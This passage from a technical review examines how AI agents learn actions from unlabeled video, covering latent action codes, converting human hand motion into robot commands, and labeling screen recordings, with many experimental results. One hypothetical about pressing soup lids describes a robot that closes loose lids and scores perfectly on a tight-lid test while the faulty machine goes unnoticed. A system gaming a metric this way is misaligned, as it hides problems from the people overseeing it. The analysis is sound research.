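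Ye and colleagues also compared codes with ordinary inferred actions. In one test, the video showed real robots, while the 1,000 recorded demonstrations came from a simulation in which an arm pushes blocks. On familiar blocks, LAPA succeeded in 34% of attempts, compared with 18% for a policy trained on actions inferred by an inverse dynamics model and 65% for a policy trained on the video's true actions. Codes seem to work better than an inverse dynamics model when the recordings look unlike the video, but in this test they gave well under half the improvement over training without the video that the true actions gave.

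Morin and colleagues found that translating the codes into commands before cloning, instead of afterward, consistently improved their agents' performance on Procgen. Both orders far outperformed ordinary labeling when recorded actions were scarce, but tended to do worse when those actions were plentiful.

### The largest change, whoever caused it

Suppose a video shows someone sorting parts at a bench while a passer-by wanders about in the background. At each step, the hand moves left or right, and so does the passer-by, independently of the hand. The hand's movement changes 400 pixels and the passer-by's changes 2,500. Each of these pixels gets one unit brighter or darker, depending on the direction. The code can take only two values, so it can record one of the two directions. The forward model's squared error is then:

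| What the code records | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,900 |
| The hand's direction | 2,500 |
| The passer-by's direction | 400 |

Training minimizes this error, so the code records the passer-by. If the passer-by were farther away and changed only 100 pixels, the code would record the hand instead. A code with four values could record both directions and leave no error, but the policy would then have to predict the passer-by as well as the hand.

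The passer-by's movement is an exogenous change, meaning a change in the video that the demonstrator did not cause. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out its effect for a simplified method in which the encoder and forward model are both linear. They write the next frame as $o' = o + q + \varepsilon$, where $q$ is the change that the demonstrator caused and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. If neither depends on the current frame, the training loss becomes

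$$\mathbb{E}\, \lVert (BD - I)(q + \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

Here $D$ turns the change into a code, $B$ turns the code back into a change, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a change as it is. Minimizing this loss is the same as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Only the sum $q + \varepsilon$ appears in the formula, so training cannot favor the demonstrator's part.

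In simulations, Zhang and colleagues let other agents cause some of the change in the picture. When the other agents caused half as much change as the demonstrator, the code captured the demonstrator's actions first. When they caused twice as much, it captured their actions first, and no code size excluded them. Random noise spread evenly over the picture did little harm because it varies about equally in every direction.

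The analysis also shows that if the demonstrator's actions are predictable from the current frame, the forward model can predict their effects without the code. In the simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less the code contained about the actions. Suppose a cook always turns off the burner before lifting the pan. The forward model can learn that the knob is about to turn, so the code can leave this out, and a decoder that receives only codes can't produce the command to turn the knob. This is worrying for routine precautions, because careful people take them every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend video of more varied and exploratory behavior. Giving the decoder the frame as well as the code could also help. LAPA's last stage trains on frames, so it could learn the cook's habit, but only if the recorded demonstrations include it.

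### Why exogenous change always gets in

Even when the demonstrator causes most of the change, latent action codes can also depend on changes the demonstrator didn't cause. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove this for linear models in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. They split each situation into a part that the actions control and an exogenous part that changes by itself. If the exogenous change varies in every direction in which a frame can vary, every code that minimizes the reconstruction error depends on the next exogenous state.

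To prove this, we start with a code that contains no trace of the next exogenous state. We keep its forward model but replace the code with one that copies from the next frame everything this forward model can express. The new code removes the error caused by the unpredictable exogenous part of the next frame, as far as the forward model can express it. The old code could not remove this error, so it was not the best one.

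The passer-by at the bench changes only some of the pixels, so he doesn't meet the theorem's condition by himself. Camera shake, flickering light and compression affect nearly the whole picture, which makes the condition plausible for real video. But the theorem doesn't quantify the resulting contamination, which could still be tiny.

Lee and colleagues used a swap test to check whether LAPA's action codes contain only movement. They paired robot videos with altered copies in which software had replaced the robot with a different one making the same movements. The encoder received the original frame from before a step and the altered frame from after it. The forward model then received the same original frame and the resulting code. If the code had contained only the movement, the output would have shown the original robot in its new position, but it looked like the other robot.

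Lee and colleagues put numbers on this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how close one picture is to another:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

$M$ is the largest possible pixel value and $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the mean squared error, so a 10-decibel (dB) drop means ten times the error. The forward model was largely copying the other robot from the code. As a prediction of the original robot's next frame, the swapped output was 7.3 dB worse than an ordinary reconstruction, or more than five times the error. As a prediction of the altered frame, it was only 1.9 dB worse than an ordinary reconstruction of the altered video, or about one and a half times the error.

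LAPA reconstructed the altered footage only 1.4 dB worse than the original, so the altered footage itself was not the main problem. The test shows that LAPA's codes can contain information about how the next frame looks. It probably overstates how much irrelevant change the codes contain in normal video, where one robot doesn't turn into another between frames.

### Moving backgrounds and a few recorded actions

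Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested how exogenous change affects the finished agent. They recorded trained agents controlling four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, for 5,000 runs each. They then added background videos, camera shake and changes in the body's color as distractors. A policy cloned from all the true actions still did well with these distractors, so the frames contained enough information to act on.

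The researchers checked the codes with a linear probe, a linear formula fitted to predict the true action from the code. The smaller the probe's error, the more of the action one can read off the code. LAPO's codes did poorly on this test when there were distractors. Nikulin and colleagues then made several changes to the method, including enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, training the encoder on frames up to ten steps apart, and having the forward model predict a compressed description of the next frame instead of its pixels. Together, the changes reduced the probe's error to about an eighth of its earlier value.

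The agents improved much less. Their scores at most doubled, and they did only slightly better than policies cloned directly from the few recorded actions. A very large code can contain the action along with nearly everything else that happened, and the policy has to learn to predict all of it. The extra information doesn't lower the probe's score, because the probe only tests whether the action can be recovered from the code.

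Using the recorded actions earlier in training helped most. LAPO uses them only for the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues also used them to train the encoder, whose codes had to predict the recorded actions. With recordings for about 2.5% of the runs, this raised scores more than fourfold on average, to 44% of the score of an agent trained to imitate all the true actions. Zhang and colleagues had needed recorded actions for only 1% of the data, but in a linear simulation.

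At 2.5%, OpenAI's 70,000 hours of Minecraft video would need 1,750 hours of recordings, not much less than OpenAI used for its ordinary labeling model. Nobody knows whether the same ratio would apply, since a much larger collection might need a smaller share.

In the same experiments, an ordinary labeling model trained on recorded actions learned to ignore the background videos and the body's color completely, because they didn't help it predict actions. However, it was less accurate than the partly supervised codes when the backgrounds were new, because it had learned only from the few backgrounds in its recordings.

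For internet video, a bigger obstacle is that nobody can add the true actions to existing footage. The recorded actions would have to come from a robot, while the videos show people. Nikulin and colleagues tested a milder mismatch by training on video of three bodies and using recorded actions only from a fourth. The resulting agents did no better than agents that had simply cloned the recordings. Ye and colleagues' method, LAPA, did benefit from video of people, but Nikulin and colleagues classify the footage it used as free of distractors.

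### Telling the method what matters

Object masks can also steer the codes toward the demonstrator. In *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026), someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and an existing image model then marks the agent's pixels throughout the video. The training loss counts the forward model's error only on those pixels, so a passer-by elsewhere in the picture no longer affects it.

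Fechner and colleagues compared several methods on simulated bodies similar to those in the earlier experiments and on robot-arm tasks, with distractors in both. A probe error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average action, and a score of 1 matches the expert:

| Method | Added information | Probe error, bodies | Score, bodies | Probe error, arm | Score, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
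| LAPO | None | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Optical flow | Motion estimates and masks | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Object masks | A box around the agent | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Recorded actions | 128,000 labeled steps | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

Masks worked about as well as recorded actions on the arm but clearly less well on the bodies, even though the two methods had nearly equal probe errors there. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained with recorded actions hold up better when an agent drifts into unfamiliar situations. The mismatch between probe error and performance is another reason not to rely on the probe alone. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that such indirect measures suit rough screening but not fine ranking.

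Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, barely helped in this comparison. But Lee and colleagues found that training the codes to predict it raised a simulated cheetah's score from 0.05 to 0.18, slightly more than recorded actions did. Their distractors were drifting colors and camera angles, with no background videos. Optical flow works well for ignoring color changes but poorly for ignoring a passer-by, whose movement produces flow just as a hand's does.

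Lee and colleagues also explain why predicting such a target works. Let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be the codes for the same movement in front of two different backgrounds, and let $W$ be the linear map that predicts the target from the code. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\, \lVert W(z - \tilde z) \rVert^2 \le 6L + 3\eta$$

$L$ is the average prediction error, and $\eta$ is the most the target can differ between the backgrounds. For recorded actions, $\eta$ is zero, so accurate predictions force the codes to agree, but only in the parts of the code that $W$ uses. A robot arm command typically has about seven numbers, so if the code has 128, most of it can still vary freely with the background.

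Another option is to replace the pixels with visual features that respond less to irrelevant changes. Lee and colleagues tried DINOv2, an existing image model whose output tends to emphasize objects over backgrounds. They also tried training on pairs of videos that show the same movement under different conditions, where the code from one video has to help rebuild the other. They applied these remedies to real robot video and measured how well a linear formula could predict the movement of the robot's hand from the codes:

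| Training | Error in predicting hand movement |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.42 |
| Paired videos | 0.36 |
| DINOv2 features | 0.32 |
| Recorded actions | 0.12 |

In the swap test, all three remedies made the output look more like the original robot than the replacement. But removing most of the contamination is not enough to make a code informative about the action. None of the codes, even with recorded actions, predicted the rotation of the hand or the opening of the gripper better than a constant guess. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, but the gap is still serious, because a robot that can't detect when the demonstrator let go of a glass has missed the most consequential action in the clip. Ye and colleagues had trouble with grasping too. When LAPA failed to pick something up, it was usually because it had closed the gripper too early.

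Most of these remedies need someone to decide beforehand what matters. Someone has to choose which commands to record or whose body to mask, and paired videos have to differ in exactly the things the code should ignore. Filming the bench with two cameras would help the code ignore camera shake, but not the passer-by, who would appear in both videos. DINOv2 features and unmasked optical flow don't require a choice for each task, but they have general criteria for what is important in a picture built in, and a passer-by may well meet them.

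The right choice also depends on what the agent will control. In first-person video, the view turns because the demonstrator turned it. Turning the view is an action for a Minecraft agent but a distraction for a robot arm under a fixed camera. Ye and colleagues found that some of LAPA's codes represented changes in camera view, which they suggest could be useful for navigation.

### When a bystander's step becomes the demonstrator's action

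In the bench example, the code records only which way the passer-by moves. Suppose the decoder is trained on recorded actions from a workshop where a colleague stands behind the demonstrator. Because they work together, the colleague steps the same way as the demonstrator's hand 90% of the time. The decoder learns to translate "someone steps left" into "move the hand left", which is correct for 90% of the recordings, and its accuracy on held-out recordings would also be 90%. In the web videos, the passers-by move independently of the demonstrator's hand, so the translation is correct only half the time.

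The policy has learned to predict where people in the background are about to go, and the decoder turns these predictions into arm movements. When someone walks left past the robot, its arm swings left, although no demonstrator did this in response to a passer-by. This action error is unusual because the label describes what somebody else did, whereas labeling models usually confuse two things that the demonstrator might have done.

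This failure is most direct in LAPO, where every command comes from a code. LAPA discards its code outputs and trains further on recorded commands, so bad codes mainly give it a worse starting point. The distractor experiments measured how much agents' scores fell but did not test whether an agent moves along with a bystander. A robot that did so could still score well in tests without bystanders.

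Removing bystanders from view would be a mistake, because demonstrators react to them. Lee and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's actions don't depend on the exogenous state. This fails if a child reaches across the bench and the demonstrator pulls the knife away. The code for that moment should describe only the hand, but the policy has to see the child to learn when to pull back. Fechner and colleagues mask only the forward model's error, which leaves the child in the input frames. They also tried blacking out everything except the agent in those frames, and the resulting codes were equally accurate on their benchmarks. A developer relying on that result might black out the policy's frames too, and the robot would then learn to handle a knife from videos that don't show the child.

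## Robots: turning human hand movements into robot commands

A robot learning to cook from videos has motors instead of muscles, and often fewer fingers than the cook, so even a perfect record of the cook's hand movements wouldn't tell it what commands to send to its motors. Kumar, Gupta and Malik (2019), in *Learning Navigation Subroutines from Egocentric Videos*, faced a simple version of this problem. Their robot could stay where it was, turn 30 degrees left or right, or roll forward 40 centimeters. They trained a labeling model on 45,000 of the robot's random moves, then used it to label videos of walks through buildings. By design, the walker had different moves from the robot. They wanted the model to output the move the robot should have made to get from one frame to the next, "and not the action actually taken by the expert" (the walker).

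Suppose the walker turns left by 20 degrees. The robot can't do that, so the best available label is its own 30-degree turn. The robot then overshoots, but a policy that uses a new camera image after each move can correct for it.

A label can differ from what the demonstrator did and still be right. For a robot, it makes more sense to call a label an action error if the command would not produce the change that the person produced. Someone still has to decide which change matters, because the robot often can't copy the path of the hand, the path of the object and the force on the object all at once.

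### Steering a robot or filming a person

Developers who want recorded actions usually get them by teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task while software logs the commands. The October overview *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes "data collection factories" where people do nothing else. The robot can make the logged movements, but every recording requires a robot and an operator. The operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

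Filming people is much cheaper. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, describes combining cameras worn on the head or on glasses with hand and wrist tracking. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), adding human video to robot recordings nearly doubled performance in situations that only the human video covered, but only when the robot model's earlier training was diverse enough.

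Kim, Wu and Finn (2023) built an early system of this type in *Giving Robots a Hand*. They strapped a camera to a person's forearm and blacked out the top 36% of every image to hide the hand. They masked the robot camera's images the same way, trained a labeling model on the robot's own play, and used it to label the human video. Policies trained with this video succeeded 58 percentage points more often in new settings and tasks than policies trained on robot recordings alone. Although the hand was hidden, the labeling model could infer a grasp from the object, which stops shifting, rises and casts a shadow when grasped. Those cues are missing when someone touches an object without moving it.

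### From hand pose to joint commands

The most direct approach is to estimate the position of the person's hand and calculate the joint angles that would put a robot's hand there. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru et al., 2026) applies this approach to ordinary single-camera video. Existing vision models track the hand and build a 3D model of the object, which the system then follows from frame to frame. The system first matches the robot's fingertips to the person's, ignoring forces. It then searches for commands in a physics simulator, trying 1,024 variations at a time and keeping those that best reproduce the recorded motion.

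The developers chose a scoring rule for this search that prioritizes copying the object's movement. It penalizes an error in the object's position ten times as heavily as an equal error in the hand's position, and it gives very little weight to the finger joints. So the robot may hold a whisk quite differently from the cook as long as the whisk moves in the same way.

The simulator also fills in things the video doesn't show. Paliwal and colleagues apply small random pushes during the search so the search favors grasps that don't slip. The firmness of the grip therefore comes from the simulation, not the person. They also penalize the robot for not touching the object whenever the person's hand was within a certain distance of it. This prevents many failed pickups, but if a cook holds a hand just above a pan to feel the heat, the same rule would push the robot to touch the pan.

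On 655 reconstructed clips, the search succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 25% for an earlier method. Most of the improvement came from holding the object still at the start while the robot's hand found a good position. Success meant that the object stayed, on average, within 10 centimeters and about 29 degrees of its reconstructed path. The system reconstructs the hand and one object but not their surroundings, so a robot could meet that standard while whisking the air beside the bowl.

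Paliwal and colleagues do not report how accurate the final commands were, and for ordinary video nobody knows the correct commands. They tested their object tracking on videos with known positions, but they supplied the true hand poses, so that test doesn't measure errors in estimating hand poses either. They replayed ten of the resulting motions on a real pair of robot arms at about half speed, after aligning the starting positions by hand. They did not train a policy or compare the results with teleoperated data.

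Most online video is also unsuitable. Of 2,000 ten-second clips from an existing collection already filtered for hands touching objects, only 187 showed meaningful handling and 83 passed the quality check. A filter this strict could change which habits remain in the data, for example by removing clips in which someone leaves the frame to fetch oven gloves.

### Repainting the person as a robot

Another approach edits the video so that a robot appears to do the task, then labels the edited video. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, compare this to software that shows a shopper wearing a different shirt. Their system, RoboTryOn, works in four steps:

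1. It picks out frames in which the hands are nearly still, usually four to seven per video.
2. An image model erases the person's arm in each of these frames and paints in the robot's.
3. A video model fills in the motion between them, guided by a stick figure of the person's hand.
4. A labeling model looks at two frames one second apart and infers the robot's joint commands between them.

The researchers recorded 50 human videos for each of 11 tabletop tasks. For four tasks, which involved picking something up and putting it in a container, they also had 50 teleoperated recordings per robot. For the other seven, including pouring and opening an air fryer, they had only the human videos. On those seven tasks, adding the converted videos raised the average success rate from 3% to 73% on one two-armed robot and from 1% to 47% on another. Two earlier methods that convert hand poses directly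 stayed below 10% on both robots.

The researchers didn't know the true commands, so they checked the labels by replaying them in a simulated copy of each scene. The robot completed the task in 69.7% of 66 episodes using the labels, compared with 34.8% using commands converted directly from hand poses. The gap was widest for a ball, where the robot succeeded in 15 of 22 attempts with the labels and 2 of 22 with direct conversion. Direct conversion brought the hand close to the object but often failed to grip it.

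RoboTryOn is better at gripping partly because it copies the person less closely. The stick figure is only a rough guide, and the image model fills in the fingers based on how this robot normally holds things. But if a person rests a finger on a cup to steady it, the model might generate a full grasp because the robot used one in its recordings. The labels could then match the edited video perfectly but still be wrong about what the person did.

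The researchers also compared human video with teleoperation on the four container tasks. Each policy in this comparison made 112 attempts, and the hours are the total recording time for all four tasks:

| Demonstrations per task | Teleoperated: success | Teleoperated: person-hours | Human video: success | Human video: person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1.1 | 13% | 0.2 |
| 30 | 35% | 3.2 | 25% | 0.6 |
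| 50 | 47% | 5.3 | 36% | 0.9 |
| 100 | not tested | not tested | 52% | 1.9 |

One converted video was less useful than one teleoperated recording, but 100 videos did about as well as 50 recordings for roughly a third of the labor. That figure excludes the recordings used to train RoboTryOn itself, which included the teleoperated demonstrations of the same four tasks. The training recordings for this robot totaled 3.8 hours of footage, which adds 16 person-hours at the paper's rate of 14 minutes of footage per person-hour. A developer has to make these recordings only once per robot, so the labor saved grows with the number of tasks.

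Copying the person exactly, including their speed, wasn't always best. People worked about 25% faster than the teleoperated robot, and the policy learned to move at their pace. When the researchers slowed the videos to the robot's usual speed before converting them, success on the container tasks rose from 76% to 86%.

### Robot video that nobody performed

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) replace the demonstrator with a video generator in *DreamGen*. They adapt the generator to a particular robot using teleoperated recordings, then give it a starting picture and an instruction such as "water the flowers", and it generates a video of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model infers the commands from the video, and a policy learns from the video and the inferred commands.

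The humanoid robot's recordings showed only picking things up and putting them down. With 50 generated videos for each of 14 new behaviors, the robot's average score on those behaviors rose from 11% to 43%. On 13 tasks in places where nobody had recorded the robot, its average score rose from 0% to 29%. These scores include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in a pouring task.

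The researchers also tested whether generated video could stand in for more teleoperation. Each robot learned from 10 to 25 recordings per task, from the same recordings plus generated video, or from all the recordings they had, which was 40 to 100 per task:

| Robot | Few recordings | Few recordings and generated video | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, four tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
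| Franka arm, three tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, two tasks | 21% | 46% | 38% |

Generated video always helped, but on two of the three robots, more teleoperation recordings helped more. The result for the third robot comes from one task, tic-tac-toe. In a simulated kitchen, a policy trained only on 240,000 generated videos succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 17% for one trained on 720 recordings and 32% for one trained on 2,400.

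Jang and colleagues give no numerical error for their labels. They replayed some of the commands in simulation to see whether failures came from the labeling model or the video, and found that most came from the video. The video generator doesn't always follow its instruction. In their benchmark, human judges found that one of the best generators carried out the requested new behavior in about three quarters of its videos. If the instruction is to close a box and the video shows the robot patting it, a robot trained on that example learns to pat the box when told to close it, even if the labels are correct.

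### What the camera misses

How hard a person grips something is mostly invisible. To hold an object of mass $m$ between two fingertips, each finger has to press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the friction between finger and object. If $\mu$ is 0.5, an empty milk carton weighing 200 grams needs about 2 newtons per finger and a full one weighing 1.2 kilograms needs about 12. The cartons look the same from outside, and so do the hands holding them. A robot that copies only the position of the fingers may drop the full carton or crush the empty one.

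Contact is also uncertain. Paliwal and colleagues note that a single camera can't always distinguish a hand touching an object from a hand passing in front of it. Fingers behind the object are hidden, so their positions are guesses based on what hands usually do. RoboTryOn uses two cameras side by side, which helps with depth and with hands that leave one camera's view, but its developers say that the labels still "cannot capture forces" and aren't accurate enough for tight insertion.

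Success rates can hide the problem. RoboTryOn counted brushing as a success when the brush reached an area marked with tape, and counted pouring as a success when the bottle tilted over the cup. A robot could pass both tests without pressing on the brush or judging how much it had poured.

Labels can also leave out how a person gathers information. The robots in RoboTryOn's recordings never moved their necks, so its labeling model always infers a still neck. This caused no trouble with the human videos, which came from a fixed camera. But if a person wearing a head-mounted camera leaned over to check that a burner was off, the frames would show the view changing, while the label would be a command to keep the robot's head still.

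### Correcting wrists and checking touch

Some errors have simple corrections. RoboTryOn's labeling model locates the wrist less accurately than the software that reconstructs the person's hand. RoboTryOn therefore replaces the inferred wrist position with the reconstructed one and recomputes the arm joints, keeping the inferred wrist angle and fingers. This raised the success rate from 48% to 73% on the seven tasks without robot recordings. In the simulated replay, the correction improved results with bottles and balls but slightly worsened them with boxes, from 16 successes in 22 attempts to 14.

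For hand poses, *DexStitch* (2026) estimates where each finger touched the object and adjusts the robot's joints until its fingertips meet those points. This makes the contact locations more accurate but doesn't show how hard the person pressed.

Developers can also reject bad videos before labeling them. In *VeriTouch*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generate robot video along with the signals the gripper's touch sensors would give. One model checks whether each video follows its instruction and looks physically possible. Further checks test whether the touch signals resemble real ones, whether they start and stop with the gripper's visible contact, and whether the force seems reasonable for the task.

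The researchers tested this with four policies on five real tasks, including picking up an egg and wiping a whiteboard. Average success was 19.4% with real recordings alone, 22.9% with unchecked generated data added, and 33.8% with the same amount of checked data added instead. Unchecked data sometimes lowered scores. One policy's score at wiping the whiteboard fell from 22% to 2% with unchecked data but rose to 30% with checked data.

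Another policy succeeded 43% of the time when the researchers checked only the pictures, and 52% when they also checked touch. When they replaced the generated touch signals with signals for "no contact", success fell to 26%, below the 31% that this policy had reached with real recordings alone. The drop is partly due to training on false signals, since the policy was learning from videos of a gripper holding an egg while the touch signals showed no contact.

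Wang and colleagues also measured label quality on a real robot. They inferred the commands in 50 recordings and replayed those commands from the same starting positions. The robot completed the task 94% of the time with their labeling model's commands, compared with 74% with DreamGen's. The touch signals help the policy decide what to do, but they don't correct the labels, because the labeling model infers commands from video alone.

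### Two reasons to press a lid

Suppose a worker checks tubs of soup from a sealing machine by pressing each lid. If the lid gives, she sets the tub aside and has someone look at the machine. Another worker presses lids to close them. When a lid is already tight, videos of the two workers look alike, because each shows a thumb pressing the lid and lifting, then the tub going into a box.

The force is the first thing to get lost. Many robot controllers act like a spring between where the finger is and where the command tells it to go:

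$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

With a stiffness $K$ of 2 newtons per millimeter, testing the lid gently with 4 newtons requires a target 2 millimeters below its surface, and closing it with 30 newtons requires a target 15 millimeters below. In the video, the finger stops at the surface both times. A label based on the visible position therefore puts the target at the surface, and the robot barely presses.

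A labeling model trained on teleoperated commands can do better, but it can only label the worker's press with the force the operators usually used. If the operators typically aimed 5 millimeters below a surface, the robot presses with 10 newtons, which is too little to close the lid but more than twice the force of the test. Wang and colleagues noticed that their labels were closer to where the robot was than to where it should go next, and compensated by shifting the labels in time. This works when the hand is moving, but during a steady press the hand is still at the surface of the lid a moment later, so the shift adds no force.

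Now suppose that the force is right but the robot can't feel the lid. It learns from videos of the first worker, in which 20 of 1,000 lids are loose. A loose lid gives by 1 millimeter. RoboTryOn's labeling model uses images 224 pixels wide, so if the view covers 60 centimeters, 1 millimeter is less than half a pixel. A robot with similar images would learn to set aside 2% of tubs more or less at random. Out of 1,000 tubs, it would set aside about 20, as the worker did, but on average it would catch only 0.4 of the 20 loose ones. The robot fails because it lacks information, which a touch sensor could provide if the training data included touch.

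Finally, suppose the robot has a touch sensor and the right forces, but is trained on videos of the second worker and used to inspect tubs. When it finds a loose lid, it presses harder until the lid shuts, then packs the tub. Every tub leaves with a tight lid, so the robot gets a perfect score on a test that counts tight lids, but nobody finds out that the machine is faulty. More accurate labels would only make the robot better at the wrong task.

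None of these papers measures how often a robot misreads a person's purpose in this way. Their success rates measure whether the robot completed the task the researchers intended. In RoboTryOn and DreamGen, the purpose was known because the researchers chose the instruction for each video. *Do as I Do* uses internet clips whose purpose may be unknown, but it does not go on to train a policy that could misread it. Paliwal and colleagues point out that people also express their intentions through how their hands relate to the rest of the scene, which the system leaves out. In the soup example, the most useful clue might be the tray for rejected tubs beside the worker.

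VeriTouch's force check wouldn't settle the question either, because it tests whether the force is plausible for the instruction. For "press the lid", both 4 and 30 newtons are plausible.

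## Computer use: reconstructing clicks and typing from screen recordings

Screen recordings are often easier to label with actions than videos of hands, because a mouse click has no force to estimate and the agent uses the same mouse and keyboard as the person in the video. If a K appears in a text box, someone almost certainly pressed the K key. But a single key press can send a message or delete a file while hardly changing the screen, and it can't always be undone.

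### Three ways to label a screen recording

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divided the labeling between two models. The first identifies the type and timing of each action, such as a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The second uses that stretch of video to infer details such as where the click landed or what the person typed. The reference data came from *OpenCUA* (2025), whose software logs mouse and keyboard signals in the background while people do tasks on their own computers. The first model was trained on 154 hours of these recordings.

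The researchers collected about 10,000 hours of video, mostly tutorials. They kept stretches of at least six seconds in which 80% or more of the frames showed a cursor, which left 7,377 hours. This filter removes slides and shots of people talking to the camera, but it probably also removes some keyboard work, since many programs hide the cursor while a person types. The two models produced 1.52 million labeled actions from 39,000 videos.

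*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to infer from two consecutive screens the action that turned the first into the second. A program generated the reference data without human involvement by opening web pages, choosing actions at random and logging the results. It produced about 600,000 examples in three and a half days. The model can output six actions: clicking, releasing the button, moving the mouse, scrolling, typing and waiting.

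To find videos, the researchers had a language model write search queries for 69 applications. The same model then rated sample frames from 0 to 1 for how cleanly they showed a screen, and the researchers kept videos that averaged above 0.8. This gave them 53,125 videos, and each became one trajectory, a sequence of screens and actions.

When the frames fit more than one action, this labeling model relies on the action frequencies set in the program rather than on people's habits. The program clicked 45% of the time and waited 2% of the time, which is not how people use computers.

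The third system, FDM-1, is much larger. Standard Intelligence introduced it in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, a company post from February 2026. FDM-1 is an agent that works directly from video at 30 frames per second. The company trained a labeling model on 40,000 hours of labeled screen recordings from contractors, used that model to label its collection of 11 million hours of video, and trained FDM-1 on part of that collection. The company does not describe how it filtered the videos.

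The labeling model processes all the frames of a recording together. It first fills in the actions it can predict with the most confidence, then uses them to help predict the rest. For example, copying text changes nothing on the screen, but a paste two minutes later shows that the person must have copied something.

### How often the labels are right

Lu and colleagues tested their first model on 23 hours of held-out recordings containing 20,282 actions. For the second model, reviewers checked 500 labels on videos from the web:

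| Action | Real actions found | Detections that were real | Content judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 76% | 88% | 71% |
| Scroll | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| Typing | 64% | 89% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 78% | 37% |
| Key press | 8% | 40% | 36% |

"Key press" here means a key such as Enter or Escape, or a shortcut, not typed text. The first model found only about 70 of 842 key presses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to how little the presses change the picture. The test was lenient about timing, since a detection counted if it overlapped with the real action at all.

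The standard used for the last column is lenient in another way. Reviewers accepted a label if the action would plausibly have produced the change on the screen, even if the person had done something else. In the permission dialog example, where Enter and Escape have the same effect, they would have accepted either key. Even so, they rejected about a third of the labels. At that rate, a typical trajectory of 39 steps contains about 13 wrong labels.

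Song and colleagues report much higher accuracy: 95% for clicks, 93% for scrolling, 90% for releasing the mouse button, 89% for moving the mouse, 86% for typing and 97% for waiting. However, they measured this on web pages that their own program had visited, with 100 examples of each action. The accuracy is unknown for the videos, which show people using Photoshop, Excel and other desktop applications. Standard Intelligence gives no accuracy figures by action type.

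Newer projects use general-purpose models for the labeling. In *Video2GUI*, Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to produce 12.7 million trajectories from YouTube videos. They checked 200 random actions by hand and found more than 95% accurate. This suggests that the error rates in the table are no longer typical, although checking the model's output can't reveal actions the model missed.

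### Errors particular to screens

The model in *Watch and Learn* can't output keyboard shortcuts because its reference data rarely contained them. Song and colleagues note that most shortcuts have menu equivalents, so an agent can still do the same things. But the people in the videos do use shortcuts, and the model has to label each one as one of its six actions. Suppose a presenter presses Ctrl+S to save before every risky edit. The screen barely changes, so the model will probably label the keypress "wait", and the agent will learn to make the risky edit without saving first.

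Clicks can also leave no visible change on the screen. The researchers filtered their reference data to remove every step, except waits, that changed fewer than 50 pixels. This removed useless examples, but it also left the model with no examples of clicks that did nothing. If someone clicks "Pay" on a slow website and the receipt appears four seconds later, the labeling model may place the click at the moment the receipt appears, when the cursor is already somewhere else.

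In a screen recording, pasted text looks like very fast typing. If a bookkeeper copies an account number from an invoice into a payment form and the paste is labeled as typing, the agent learns to enter a number there but not to get it from the invoice. Given a new invoice, it may make up a plausible number. Standard Intelligence reduces this problem by giving its labeling model minutes of history, which helps if the copying happened on screen. The reviewers in *VideoAgentTrek* would have accepted the typing label because typing produces the same result on screen.

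Passwords usually appear as dots, which reveal at most the number of characters. An eight-character password drawn from the 95 characters on a standard keyboard has

$$95^8 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{15}$$

possibilities. A labeling model that has to output some text will make it up, and the one in *Watch and Learn* learned to type from a list of about 5,000 common English words. An agent trained on such labels may guess passwords, and a few wrong guesses can lock an account. Recording the real keys would correct the label but create a different problem, because the agent could memorize someone's password. A better label would tell the agent to ask the user.

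Tutorials also contain cuts. If a presenter backs up a folder during a cut and then deletes it on screen, an agent trained on the video learns only to delete it. The filter in *Watch and Learn* removes blurred transitions and zooms but, like OpenAI's filter for Minecraft videos, can miss an abrupt cut.

*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) notes that cuts and scrolling change so much of the picture that they hide the small changes made by real clicks. The system it describes, from November 2026, therefore looks for changes in one part of the screen and gives less weight to moments when the whole screen changes. This makes sense for cuts, but clicking "Send" or "Buy now" often loads a new page, so the rule could also make the system miss some of the most important clicks. The system partly compensates by giving extra weight to changes near the cursor and to moments when the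 narrator uses words like "click".

Pages also change by themselves. Suppose a website's notice asking for consent to tracking disappears after ten seconds. In the reference data, such notices disappeared because people clicked "Accept". If the cursor is nearby, the labeling model may wrongly infer that the person did the same, and the agent then learns to consent to tracking. A log of the person's mouse input would contain no click.

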